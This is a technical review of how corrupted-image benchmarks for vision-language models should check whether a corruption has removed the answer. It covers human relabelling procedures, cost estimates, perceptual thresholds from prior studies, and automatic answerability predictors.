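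Using models' accuracy instead of people's would be cheaper but unreliable. In VLM-RobustBench, the Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0 points on MMBench at the lowest severity of glass blur and 4.1 at the highest. Glass blur usually swaps neighboring pixels and smooths the result, and Saxena and colleagues increase the smoothing to raise the severity. If the amount of swapping stays the same, more smoothing would remove some of the jagged edges that swapping creates, which might make the pictures easier for models.

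Saxena and colleagues also found that models lost less accuracy at one severity than at the level below in 30% of the cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They conclude that visual severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty. But when a corruption has no real effect, the small accuracy changes at the three severities fall in random order, and five of the six possible orders contain a reversal. Even at the highest severity, about half of the MMMU-Pro results were either a loss of at most one point (about five questions) or a gain. Many of the reversals are therefore probably due to chance.

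The paper rules out sampling variance because its corruptions are repeatable. Repeating them on the same 532 questions would give the same pictures, but the severities might rank in a different order on another 532 questions.

### When a mild corruption raises accuracy

Models sometimes score higher on slightly degraded pictures than on clean ones. Sui and colleagues call this the visual quality paradox, a term from a 2025 paper by Xing, Guo and colleagues. If the effect is real, a small drop in accuracy could be the net result of losing some correct answers and gaining others.

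In VLM-RobustBench, slight darkening and slight noise raised average accuracy on MMBench by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 869 for each model. Saxena and colleagues sensibly draw no strong conclusion from these gains.

Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher than its clean baseline on MMMU-Pro in 74% of the 133 corrupted settings, but the average gain was only about half a point, or two to three questions out of 532. All 133 comparisons also use the same clean score, so if the model happened to get two or three borderline questions wrong on the clean images, most of the corruptions would appear to help.

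Most such corrections look like lucky guesses in the results from Sui and colleagues, who also interpret them as instability. Corruption changed a right answer to a wrong one in 12.0% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 4.8%. On average, the models changed their answer in about 24% of cases, so in roughly 7% they moved from one wrong answer to another. When a model changed a wrong answer, its new answer was therefore right about 41% of the time. Choosing at random among the other three options of a four-option question would give 33%, though this comparison is only approximate because the number of options varies.

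BRUCE has larger gains. On ScienceQA's chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.5% on clean pictures and 68.7% on average under side crops. On a harder chemistry set, its score rose from 0% to 13.6%. Rehman and Shafique suggest that a crop can remove distracting parts of a picture. Cropping can also help if a model shrinks every picture to a fixed size, because it leaves more pixels for whatever remains.

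The harder set is weak evidence for either explanation. All seven models scored below 22% on its clean pictures, and every clean score is a multiple of 1/46, so the set probably has only 46 questions. An average of 13.6% would then mean about six right answers.

A builder can investigate the paradox by counting the answers that become correct separately from those that become wrong, using only pictures from which people can still answer. An answer that becomes correct on a picture nobody can read is most likely a lucky guess, though the model may have picked up detail too faint for people to see.

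## Relabelling questions after an image is corrupted

Researchers who corrupt clean images can ask people the same question about each image before and after the corruption to find out which questions the corruption made unanswerable. The procedure proposed below combines the VizWiz task with precautions from later studies.

1. Show each clean picture and its question to five annotators. Keep the question if at least four give the same answer, ignoring differences in wording.
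2. Show the question with a blank picture to five other people, and drop it if most of them guess the answer.
3. Apply every corruption at every severity and save the resulting files.
4. Show each corrupted picture with its question to five annotators who have seen no other version of that picture. Each of them types an answer or chooses one of two refusals: the picture is too poor, or the answer is not in view.
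5. Have people tick the quality flaws they notice, either after they answer or in a separate task.
6. Label every combination of image, question, corruption and severity from its five replies, and publish the replies along with the labels.

With five replies, four labels cover the possible outcomes:

- kept: at least four annotators give the answer from the clean picture
- changed: at least four agree on a different answer
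- removed: at least four decline or give an answer that nobody else gives
- unclear: anything else

Here is how this might look for the milk carton and the question "When is the expiration date?", with invented replies.

| Blur severity | Date from the clean picture | Some other date | Too poor | Not in view | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | kept |
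| 3 | 2 | 2 (different) | 1 | 0 | unclear |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | removed |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | removed |

The "changed" label is for corruptions that alter the correct answer, such as mirroring. The builder should then replace the stored answer with the new one. Wrong answers that differ from person to person count toward "removed" because people who each read a different date, for example, are almost certainly guessing.

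The two refusals, one for a poor picture and one for missing content, are more informative here than in VizWiz, where annotators could not reliably tell these problems apart and nobody could check their answers. If a question asks for a date and the image is blurred, the builder knows that the date is still in the frame, so a reply of "not in view" is a mistake. If a crop cuts off the date, the same reply is right. Counting these mistakes would show how often people confuse the two refusals.

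Asking people about flaws is useful even when the builder has chosen the corruption, because the clean photographs can have flaws of their own and the ticks show whether a synthetic flaw looks like a real one. If only one person in five ticks "blur" at severity 1, that setting is milder than most of what VizWiz counts as blur. The flaws don't depend on the question, so each picture needs only one set of ticks, even if it has several questions.

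### What published suites have done

No published suite seems to have carried out the whole procedure, although the problem is known. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of how well models state their confidence on corrupted images, notes in an appendix that questions about some images become impossible to answer at higher severities.

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) describes UNK-VQA, a dataset of 99,996 examples made by editing the questions or images of an existing dataset and then labelling each edited pair as answerable or unanswerable. The edits replace a word, negate the question, swap the image, mask part of it, or copy an object and move it. Each unanswerable pair is also labelled with one of four reasons. In a sample that balanced the types of edit, the reason was missing content in the image for only 22.6% of the unanswerable examples. The others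 were hard to understand, had several plausible answers or needed outside knowledge. None of the edits adds blur or noise at graded strengths, so the labels don't show when an image becomes too poor to answer the question.

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest suite, SCEval, built from 273 questions that combine text, sound and pictures. It applies 14 corruptions at four severities, with up to three random variants of each. A team of annotators judged 19,944 corrupted sounds and pictures one by one and kept 16,049 (80.5%) as "perceptually interpretable". People can therefore check a suite of this size, and about a fifth of the variants failed even this lenient test.

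The test is lenient because a picture can be interpretable without containing the answer, so the milk carton with an unreadable date would pass. Kang and colleagues keep the original answer as the correct one. They examine in an appendix whether that answer is still defensible, but the flag they release for each corrupted variant records whether the image is interpretable.

### Human limits for recognizing a car

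The most detailed method for finding the level of corruption at which people fail comes from research on safety-critical vision systems, such as those in self-driving cars. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the principle that a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's either. They therefore had to measure how much an image can change before people's decisions are affected.

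They did not use the settings of the corruption as their scale, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening an already bright picture makes objects harder to see, while brightening a dark one makes them easier to see. Instead they defined the visual change between an original $x$ and an altered picture $x'$ as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

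Visual information fidelity (VIF) is a formula that estimates how much of the original picture's visual information remains in the altered one. It equals 1 for a perfect copy, falls towards 0 as quality drops, and exceeds 1 if the change enhances the picture. A separate formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, detects changes too faint for people to notice. A $\Delta_v$ of 0.5 means that the change is visible and that VIF estimates a loss of about half the information.

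Hu and colleagues ran their experiments with about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant had to choose between "car" and "not car". For pictures from ImageNet, the researchers used eight kinds of change, including defocus blur, frost and JPEG compression, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each kind. Five people judged every picture, giving 40,000 judgments of altered pictures and 40,000 of originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, and the researchers discarded results from participants who failed qualification tests or sanity checks.

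To turn the judgments into limits, they sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$, grouped them into intervals, smoothed the results and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They did this in two ways:

- The correctness threshold, $t_c$, is the visual change at which people's accuracy falls below their accuracy on the originals.
- The prediction threshold, $t_p$, is the visual change at which people's replies stop matching the replies to the originals, whether or not those were right. The standard for comparison is the agreement on the 5% of pairs that changed least.

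A model must then keep its accuracy for all changes up to $t_c$ and its predictions for all changes up to $t_p$. Checking that predictions stay the same doesn't require correct labels for the test images, which is useful when a developer has many unlabelled photographs.

The paper's running example is brightness. It states that a system's accuracy should not decrease while the visual change is at most 0.8, and that the share of predictions it preserves should not decrease up to 0.86. The paper's own list of thresholds has different values for brightness: 0.87 for both on ImageNet, and 0.78 and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. The example is fine as an illustration, but anyone who reuses the thresholds should take them from the list, which gives these values for ImageNet:

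| Change | Correctness threshold | Prediction threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted color channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The thresholds range from 0.48 to 0.98 across the kinds of corruption. They should be about the same if $\Delta_v$ measured how much a corruption impairs human perception. The same $\Delta_v$ can be harmless for blur but harmful for color jitter, so $\Delta_v$ is not a safe way to infer whether people can still see the car under a new corruption.

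In the contrast row, people's replies begin to change at 0.28, but their accuracy holds until 0.77. With only two possible replies, accuracy can hold only if wrong replies become right about as often as right ones become wrong. This suggests either that people hesitated a lot in 200 milliseconds or that the estimate is noisy.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the experiment, because a drop counts only if it is statistically significant. With more participants, smaller drops would be significant and the thresholds would be lower. In the paper's favor, two random subsets with 60% of the pictures gave nearly the same curves as the full data.

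Hu and colleagues compared the ranges of corruption that people tolerate with the ranges in ImageNet-C. For car recognition, ImageNet-C's brightness changes exceed the human limit, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stay within it. This supports keeping the original label for several of the ImageNet-C corruptions, at least when the label is as coarse as "car". None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some missed narrowly. The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, fell from 99.53% on the original images to 99.08% on images with noise within the human limit.

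### From a class label to a question

One threshold per corruption works when every picture has the same question, but it can be badly wrong for a mixed set of questions. Suppose half the questions are about color, which people can answer at any blur in the suite, and half are about small print, which becomes unreadable at $\Delta_v = 0.4$. People's overall accuracy drops sharply at 0.4, so the threshold would exclude every color question beyond that point, although people can still answer them. If only 2% of the questions were about small print, the drop might be too small to detect, and the builder would penalize models for failing to read illegible text. The proposed procedure therefore labels each combination separately.

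Another weakness of the measure of change is that it covers the whole picture, so it can miss damage to the small area a question depends on. A date stamp may take up 1% of a photograph, and destroying it hardly affects the total. Computing $\Delta_v$ only inside an outline of the answer region should predict the loss better, although nobody seems to have tested this. The formula also assumes a change that weakens the local signal or adds noise, so it doesn't apply to crops or to bad framing, the most common flaw in VizWiz.

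The experiment itself needs changes too:

- Nobody can find and read an expiration date in 200 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues chose this limit to make the comparison with machines fair, but annotators of a VQA benchmark need as long as they want.
- A forced choice between "car" and "not car" gives a person who sees nothing a 50% chance of being right, so a questionnaire needs a way to decline.
- Typed answers come in many wordings, and the builder has to decide which ones match.

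The researchers say their human data hold only for one task, one kind of picture and one set of changes. The limit for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, even though the question was the same. Thresholds measured on pictures of cars therefore can't be applied to pictures of milk cartons. The study's design can be reused, however. It covers the full range of damage, tests people on the clean pictures under the same conditions, and never shows one person two versions of a picture.

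### Three designs from 2026

Three recent projects each address part of the problem. They differ mainly in who or what decides that the evidence is missing.

| | VB | VAD-R | Adaptive corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Tripathi (2026), in *VB* | He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining* | Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* |
| Pictures | photographs taken twice, with one physical change | unedited photographs | clean pictures with blur, noise, compression and downsampling |
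| Better version of the same picture | yes | no | yes |
| Levels of damage | none (two versions) | none | four |
| Who decides that evidence is missing | the designer | two models, with a human check of 100 questions | the model under test |
| Reason recorded | one of eight | one or more of six | none |

VB (Visibility Benchmark) has 100 families of four items. Each family combines two photographs of a scene with two opposite questions. In one family, one question is "Is the sign text clearly readable in this photo?" The answer is no for the base photograph and yes for the other. The opposite question reverses both answers. Tripathi made the changes physically, for example by moving the camera closer or shifting an object that blocked the view, and aimed to keep everything else the same.

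The model labels the claim visibly true or visibly false, or abstains. It also gives a reason code, such as occlusion, out of frame, lighting or distance, or a need for magnification. If several reasons apply, it gives only the one that comes first in a fixed order, which starts with occlusion and then out of frame. A carton that is both half-covered and in the dark therefore gets only the occlusion code. This makes scoring simple but loses combinations of flaws, which VizWiz keeps by recording each flaw separately.

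A corruption suite could usefully ask whether the date is readable as well as what the date is. The readability question has a correct answer for every version of the picture, even when the date is gone. Six of the nine models that Tripathi tested did better on reversed questions than on changed photographs. In families where GPT-4o got the base item right, it also got 89% of the reversed questions and 80% of the changed photographs right. But the correct answers for these items come from how Tripathi built the families, not from a vote. That is reasonable for an object moved into the frame, but less so for the point at which distant text becomes readable. Tripathi required separate annotators to agree only for additional families whose correct reply is to abstain.

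VAD-R has 926 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones. He and Chen allowed several labels for the missing evidence in each unanswerable question:

| Missing evidence | Share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| Too small or low resolution | 52.4% |
| Occluded or not visible | 44.3% |
| Cropped or out of frame | 11.4% |
| Unreadable or indistinct text | 11.1% |
| Not present | 9.5% |
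| External or nonvisual information | 1.7% |

The list distinguishes more cases than the two refusals do. "Too small" and "unreadable text" roughly match "too poor", and "cropped" and "not present" match "not in view". Occlusion fits neither well, because the object is in the frame but hidden. A test builder who uses opaque patches should tell annotators which refusal to choose, or the replies will depend on how each annotator interprets the wording.

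A model produced the labels, and a second model accepted only 926 of 4,066 candidate questions. A human expert then checked 100 of the test questions and found 93 entirely correct, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. As in VizWiz, the photographs have no better versions to compare them with, so the labels show what is missing from a picture but not what removed it.

He and Chen's most useful warning for a corruption suite is about shortcuts. TUBench, an older benchmark, made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A small classifier given only the picture could tell answerable from unanswerable items with 99.7% accuracy. A corruption suite has the same weakness if every question about a heavily blurred picture is unanswerable, because a model can then learn to abstain whenever it detects blur. The suite can avoid this by asking several questions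 about the same picture, including some that can still be answered despite the blur. If the date is unreadable but the color of the cap is still visible, a model can't infer the label from the picture alone.

### Stopping where the model fails

Vo and colleagues wanted to sort models' errors by cause, such as not recognizing an object or not knowing a fact about it. They needed examples in which poor image quality was the cause, but their pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals were mostly clear. They therefore took pictures that a model recognized and damaged them in four steps:

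| Kind of damage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the Gaussian blur, in pixels | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 25 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| JPEG quality | 60 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| Size to which the picture shrinks before it is enlarged again | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

After each step, they asked the model again whether the picture showed the object. They kept the first picture for which the model no longer answered yes and labeled it a "visual-evidence failure". Pictures in which the model still recognized the object at level 4 did not get this label.

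The adaptive rule can't separate a removed answer from a model failure. Let $s_h$ be the lowest severity at which people can no longer answer, and $s_m$ the lowest at which the model fails. If $s_m < s_h$, the failure is the model's, because people can still answer from the picture at severity $s_m$. If $s_m = s_h$, the corruption may have removed the evidence needed to answer. The rule finds $s_m$ but never measures $s_h$, so it gives both cases the same label.

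Suppose people can recognize a palace in an image up to corruption level 3 but not at level 4. A weak model first fails at level 1 and a strong one at level 4. The adaptive rule labels both errors "visual-evidence failure", although only the level 4 image lacks the evidence needed to answer. If a builder read the label as "answer removed", every model's first error on a corrupted image would be blamed on the image, and weaker models would appear to have been given worse images.

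Vo and colleagues call the labels operational and specific to each model, and warn against treating them as ground truth about causes. They want to predict when repairing the picture might help a particular model, so that model's own limit is the relevant one.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, define a boundary for a group of medical images rather than for each image. They begin with cases that a model answers correctly and confidently, then add noise or blur in 14 steps, the last of which is a black image. The boundary is the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to or below the score from always giving the most common answer. They state that crossing it does not show that the visual evidence has disappeared. A doctor might still be able to read many of the images at that step, but no doctor was asked to try.

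### What the labels cost

A modest suite might have 200 questions, five corruptions, five severities and five annotators per combination:

$$200 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 25{,}000 \text{ judgments}$$

Chiu and colleagues paid workers $0.132 per image in their 2020 study, and each image took 47 seconds on average. At these rates, the 25,000 judgments would cost $3,300 and take about 326 hours. The rates are for writing captions, which probably takes longer than typing a date, but they come to only about $10 an hour and exclude the marketplace's fee. Testing the 200 questions on the clean pictures adds 1,000 judgments, or $132, and more if many candidates fail.

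No annotator may see two versions of the same picture, so the relabelling needs at least 130 people, five for each of a picture's 26 versions (25 corrupted and one clean). If each person judges one version of each of the 200 pictures, the work takes about 2.6 hours per person. The blank-picture test needs another five people.

If a question that becomes unanswerable at one severity stays unanswerable at all higher ones, a binary search can find where that happens with two or three tests for each question and corruption instead of five. Annotators judge severity 3 first. If most of them can still answer the question, they judge severity 5 next, and severity 4 only if the question is unanswerable at 5. If most of them cannot answer it at severity 3, they judge severity 2 next, and severity 1 only if it is unanswerable at 2.

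| Method | Judgments | Cost | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five severities | 25,000 | $3,300 | 326 |
| Bisecting, three tests for every question | 15,000 | $1,980 | 196 |
| Bisecting, two tests for every question | 10,000 | $1,320 | 131 |

The cost of bisecting falls between the figures in the last two rows. Bisecting takes up to three rounds, and it finds the severity at which a majority of annotators decline to answer, but it doesn't record the share who decline at every severity. A mistake in the first round also sends the search in the wrong direction. If 30% of people would decline at severity 3, at least three of five annotators will decline 16% of the time, and the search then skips severities 4 and 5.

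The number of questions matters more than the number of judgments for the precision of the results. If a corruption removes 20% of the answers at some severity, the 95% margin of error from 200 questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} = 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The suite can distinguish a loss of 20% from one of 35%, but hardly from one of 25%. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,540 questions.

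Averaging over all 25 settings reduces the margin of error less than 5,000 independent results would, because the 5,000 combinations all come from the same 200 questions, and a question about small print tends to fail under many corruptions. If the correlation between settings is 0.4, for example, the margin is 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 points if the combinations were independent.

With a fixed budget, a builder can also label more questions by using fewer annotators for each. Using three annotators instead of five would pay for 333 questions and reduce the margin of error from 5.5 to 4.3 points. This works well for estimating how often a corruption removes answers, but it makes individual labels less reliable, so it is a poor choice for deciding whether a particular model error was excusable.

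### Lucky guesses

People can answer some questions without seeing the evidence. If five people guess at random on a yes/no question, there is a 19% chance that at least four give the original answer and the combination is wrongly labelled "kept". There is also a 19% chance that at least four give the opposite answer and it is wrongly labelled "changed". With four equally likely answers, the chance of a false "kept" falls to under 2%. Open questions are therefore safer than yes/no questions, and annotators should not see the answer options of a multiple-choice benchmark.

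The blank picture in step 2 measures guessing from knowledge rather than chance, such as answering "yellow" when asked the color of a banana. Vo and colleagues ran a similar test on models, replacing the picture with a white canvas and dropping any question that at least one of their four models answered correctly. This filter and a rule against yes/no and either-or questions left 6,979 of 10,700 questions. People are better judges here because the aim is to find out what people learn from the picture, and a model may know facts that few people do.

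Dropping questions isn't the only option. If a share $g$ of people answer correctly from the blank picture and a share $k$ from the corrupted one, the share who really used the picture is roughly

$$\frac{k-g}{1-g}$$

With $k = 0.7$ and $g = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.4, so fewer than half of the people could see the answer even though 70% gave it. The formula assumes that everyone who can't see the answer guesses as they would from a blank picture. For a single question, it needs more than five people to be of much use, but it works well for averages over many questions.

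Some answers can legitimately be inferred from what remains visible in a corrupted image. A person who sees a blurred red octagon beside a road can tell that the sign reads "STOP" without making out a letter. The label "kept" is right in this case because the octagon is also available to a model as evidence.

A model's correct answer doesn't show that a question is still answerable from the corrupted image, so it can't replace relabelling. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested seven models on three benchmarks, and most stayed well above chance when the images were black or heavily blurred.

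### Memory, viewing tools and answers that return

An annotator who has read the date on a carton in the clean photograph will find it much easier to read in a blurred copy. This makes corrupted pictures seem more legible than they are, so models get blamed for errors that the corruption caused. Showing each annotator only one version of a picture prevents this. The rule has to apply even when the questions differ, because someone who has answered "What color is the cap?" from the clean photograph may also have noticed the date.

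The tools annotators use to view images can change the labels just as much. If annotators can turn a picture upright, as the VizWiz workers could, rotation will almost never make a question unanswerable, so nearly every error on a rotated picture will count against the model. That seems fair for a benchmark of pictures taken with phones held sideways, but the benchmark's builder should state which viewing tools the annotators had.

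Zooming is nearly essential, because a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to a fifth of its width in an 800-pixel panel, and annotators may not be able to read small print even in the clean version. Annotators should see the same files the model is given. These are the shrunken files if the builder shrinks pictures beforehand, but the full-size ones if the model shrinks them internally, because that loss of detail is part of the model.

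Bisecting fails if a question becomes answerable again at a higher severity. This can happen when brightening a dark photograph reveals a printed label before washing it out. Random noise may also cover a digit at severity 2 but leave it visible at severity 3 if the program draws a new pattern each time. Strengthening the same pattern at each severity reduces this problem. Answerability labels should refer to the saved file, not the severity setting, because another random draw can hide different details.

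Crops and Gaussian blur are safer to bisect. If each crop lies inside the previous one, a stronger crop shows nothing that the weaker one did not. Apart from rounding, a wider Gaussian blur is the same as a narrower one blurred further, so it can't restore detail either. People could still do better on the stronger version if the crop removes a distraction, but this should be rare.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers at seven levels of blur with their answers to the sharp pictures. Many answers stayed the same through all seven levels, even when people could not have made out the outlines of objects. Some others changed at one level and went back to the original at a stronger one. Because answers can return in this way, Hao and Floresca recorded every step instead of stopping at the first failure.

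How often people's judgments reverse is unknown, but a builder who bisects can estimate it for $330 by picking 20 of the 200 questions at random and having annotators judge them at all 25 settings, which takes 2,500 judgments. Some reversals will occur only because there are few annotators, so a second panel of five should check each apparent one. If several reversals under a particular corruption survive this check, that corruption needs judgments at every severity.

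## Using automatic predictors in place of annotators

Relabeling a modest suite costs a few thousand dollars, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of questions. Using software to decide whether a corruption has removed an answer would be far cheaper. No software yet does this well enough to replace people, but existing software may reduce the number of cases they have to judge.

### General image-quality scores

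The simplest candidate is a program that rates a picture's quality without needing an undistorted original. Chiu and colleagues ran five such programs on all their VizWiz images. BRISQUE and NIQE compute hand-chosen statistics, while CNN-NRIQA, DNN-NRIQA and NIMA are neural networks trained on image-quality datasets. For all five, the scores of recognizable and unrecognizable images overlapped heavily, so no cutoff would separate the two groups.

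Chiu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the artificial distortions common in image-quality datasets, such as compression and Gaussian blur, differ from the effects of poor focus, lighting and framing. The second is that an image can have low overall quality and still be recognizable.

The difference between artificial and natural distortions matters less for a corruption suite, which uses artificial distortions. A quality score might correctly rank several blurred copies of one photograph, but the score is the same for every question about a picture. If a blur hides the expiration date on a milk carton but not the color of its cap, no cutoff on the score can label the question about the date unanswerable and the question about the cap answerable.

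### Classifiers trained on the VizWiz labels

Chiu and colleagues then trained their own classifier to predict whether people would find an image unrecognizable. It uses ResNet-152, a 152-layer network already trained to recognize objects in ImageNet. They left this network unchanged and trained only two small layers on top.

The classifier's F1 score was 71.2, compared with 15.5 for random guessing. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unrecognizable) and recall (the share of unrecognizable images that the classifier flags). Recall was 75.1%, which implies a precision of about 68%, so people could describe nearly a third of the flagged images. A cruder method based on SIFT keypoints, distinctive spots that poor-quality images tend to lack, had a precision of 87.2% but found only 42.3% of the unrecognizable images.

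They also used the classifier to remove images from the training set of two captioning models, which barely affected the captions. On CIDEr-D, a measure of how closely captions match those written by people, one model scored 42.9 after this filtering, 43.6 with all the images, and 41.9 with a random sample of the same size as the filtered set. Captioning the unrecognizable images had cost $3,829, so such a filter could make annotation cheaper. But while wrongly discarding a few images does little harm in training, a wrong label in a benchmark means either that a model's failure goes uncounted or that a model is penalized for missing an answer that nobody could see.

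Recognizability also does not depend on the question. The answerability models from Gurari and colleagues predict directly whether a question is unanswerable. Their average precision is high if they rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones, and guessing gives about 29.

| What the model uses | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, read by a small text network (LSTM) | 49.0 | 23.3 |
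| Image alone, as ResNet-152 features | 64.0 | 51.8 |
| Image and question together | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| A VQA model's own probability for the answer "unanswerable" | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| An existing detector of irrelevant questions, without retraining | 30.6 | 38.3 |

The existing detector generated a caption for the image and compared the caption with the question. It was trained on questions paired with good-quality but unrelated images, and on VizWiz it did hardly better than guessing.

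Le and colleagues later reached an average precision of 77.0 on the 2020 test set. They combined BERT, a pretrained text network, with a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much like words. Without pretraining, the same design scored 59.0.

Chiu and colleagues also built models to predict why a question is unanswerable. Besides the three-class version described earlier, they tried versions that predict answerability and recognizability separately. The best version had an average precision of 74.0 for finding unanswerable questions. Among questions that really were unanswerable, it scored 87.7 for identifying those with unrecognizable images, compared with about 31 for guessing.

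The 87.7 score is impressive, but the reasons are too coarse for a corruption suite. The three-way labels put every unanswerable question about a recognizable image under "missing content". A milk carton with a blurred date is still recognizable, so a perfect model would predict "missing content" for a question about the date, even though the date is in the frame and blur has made it unreadable.

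### Shortcuts in the question and the image

If only the photograph determined whether people can answer, a model that never sees it should do no better than chance. The question-only model's score of 49.0 shows that the wording of VizWiz questions is also informative. Some of this information is legitimate, because poor image quality affects questions about color less than questions about small print, and a recording that was cut short may not contain a proper question.

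A model given only the question can't replace an annotator who looks at the picture. In a corruption suite, the question "When is the expiration date?" is the same at every severity, so the model makes the same prediction for a clean image and a completely black one. It could still look fairly accurate overall if date questions usually become unanswerable.

He and Chen measured such shortcuts in newer benchmarks by training small classifiers on either the question or the image. In MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, the text-only classifier was right 90.2% of the time. For their own benchmark, VAD-R, they discarded questions whose wording made the label predictable, reducing 30,386 candidates to 8,357 before further checks. Half of the finished benchmark is unanswerable, and the text-only classifier scored 48.2% on it, no better than chance.

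In a corruption suite, severity is a shortcut too, so the builder should measure a predictor's accuracy separately for each corruption and severity.

### Signals inside a vision-language model

Newer methods look for signs of unanswerability inside a vision-language model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, trained a linear classifier on the scores that a model assigns to every possible first word of its reply. They used the VizWiz training questions to train the classifier and the validation questions to test it.

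The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Zhao, Xu and colleagues got about 0.89 to 0.91 with several models, including InstructBLIP. When they asked InstructBLIP directly whether each question was answerable, it was right 40% of the time, less than the 68% it would have scored by always replying "answerable". The linear classifier using the same prompt was right 82% of the time.

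In October 2026, *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* reported a very different result for InstructBLIP. Without changing the model's weights, the study tested its confidence, its internal representations and several other signals on 2,000 examples from UNK-VQA, the dataset of edited images and questions described earlier. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.54. On images with a masked part, the edit most like an opaque patch, the five representative methods scored between 0.48 and 0.51.

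The two studies used different signals and probably different versions of InstructBLIP, but the datasets may matter more. In VizWiz, questions about poor photographs are more often unanswerable, so recognizing a poor photograph helps predict answerability. Zhao, Xu and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separated the classes well, and they warn that this may indicate bias in the datasets. The UNK-VQA sample contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples for each type of edit, so recognizing the type of edit does not help.

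He and Chen's results are consistent with this. They trained the method from *The First to Know* on VAD-R with a small Qwen model. Its AUROC was 0.91 on other VAD-R questions but only 0.56 on UNK-VQA. Their own method fell from 0.93 to 0.58. A corruption suite that asks both answerable and unanswerable questions about each degraded picture is closer to UNK-VQA in this respect, so a predictor trained on VizWiz will probably do much worse on such a suite than on VizWiz.

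*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* tested whether a model's answer depends on the relevant part of the picture by covering the object that the question was about. InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when a random area was covered, but the size of the fall predicted answerability no better than chance (AUROC 0.5004). One reason is that the software found a usable region in only 54.7% of the examples. Another is that a model can depend on evidence that isn't sufficient to answer the question. If it guesses a date from a blurred milk carton, covering the carton may lower its confidence even though the date was already unreadable.

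Confidence is not a safe substitute either. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, replaced images with a blank one and measured how much of its confidence a model kept:

$$L = \min\left(\frac{\text{confidence with the blank image}}{\text{confidence with the original image}},\ 1\right)$$

They also measured how much the model's replies changed after blurring, cropping, darkening or adding noise to the image, and after prompts that checked whether the answer was grounded in it. Across four models and four datasets, $L$ was the largest of the three scores in 99.7% of cases. Models seem to stay confident without any picture, although the scores are not on comparable scales. A high $L$ can also be harmless, because a model that confidently replies "unanswerable" to a blank image also gets a high $L$.

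On VizWiz, using these three scores instead of confidence alone raised the AUROC for what the paper calls failure diagnosis from 0.707 to 0.817. Prakash and colleagues labeled every wrong reply on VizWiz an "answerability failure", even if people could answer the question, so this result does not measure how well the scores detect unanswerable questions. In a corruption suite, the same labeling would merge model failures with cases where the corruption removed the answer, which a builder wants to separate.

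Another recent method, *CLIP-UP* by Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), detects questions that do not fit their image. It multiplies CLIP's numerical representations of the image and the question element by element, and gives the result to a vision-language model as an extra input. Vardi and colleagues define unanswerable questions as those with clear flaws in the input, and exclude uncertainty. A question about an expiration date fits a picture of a milk carton even if the date is too blurred to read, so this method is unlikely to detect the problem.

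### Vision-language models as judges

A builder can also show the corrupted picture to a vision-language model and ask whether the question is answerable. On VAD-R, He and Chen tested 11 models this way. The three closed-source models correctly labeled 94.9% of the unanswerable questions on average, but they also labeled 31.6% of the answerable ones as unanswerable. For the eight open-source models, the figures were 78.0% and 22.8%.

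With these error rates, many of the judge's flags will be wrong if most questions are still answerable. Suppose a corruption removes the answer to 200 of 1,000 questions. At the closed-source rates, the judge would correctly flag about 190 of these as unanswerable and wrongly flag about 253 of the other 800, so more than half of the flagged questions would still be answerable.

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges on a related task, assessing replies to blind and low-vision users' questions about videos. Another model inserted one or two of 12 types of failure into good replies, and the judges had to identify them. GPT-5.4, the best of the seven judges, identified a single inserted failure 52.6% of the time. It could name two types, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The best open-source judge identified the failure 24.6% of the time.

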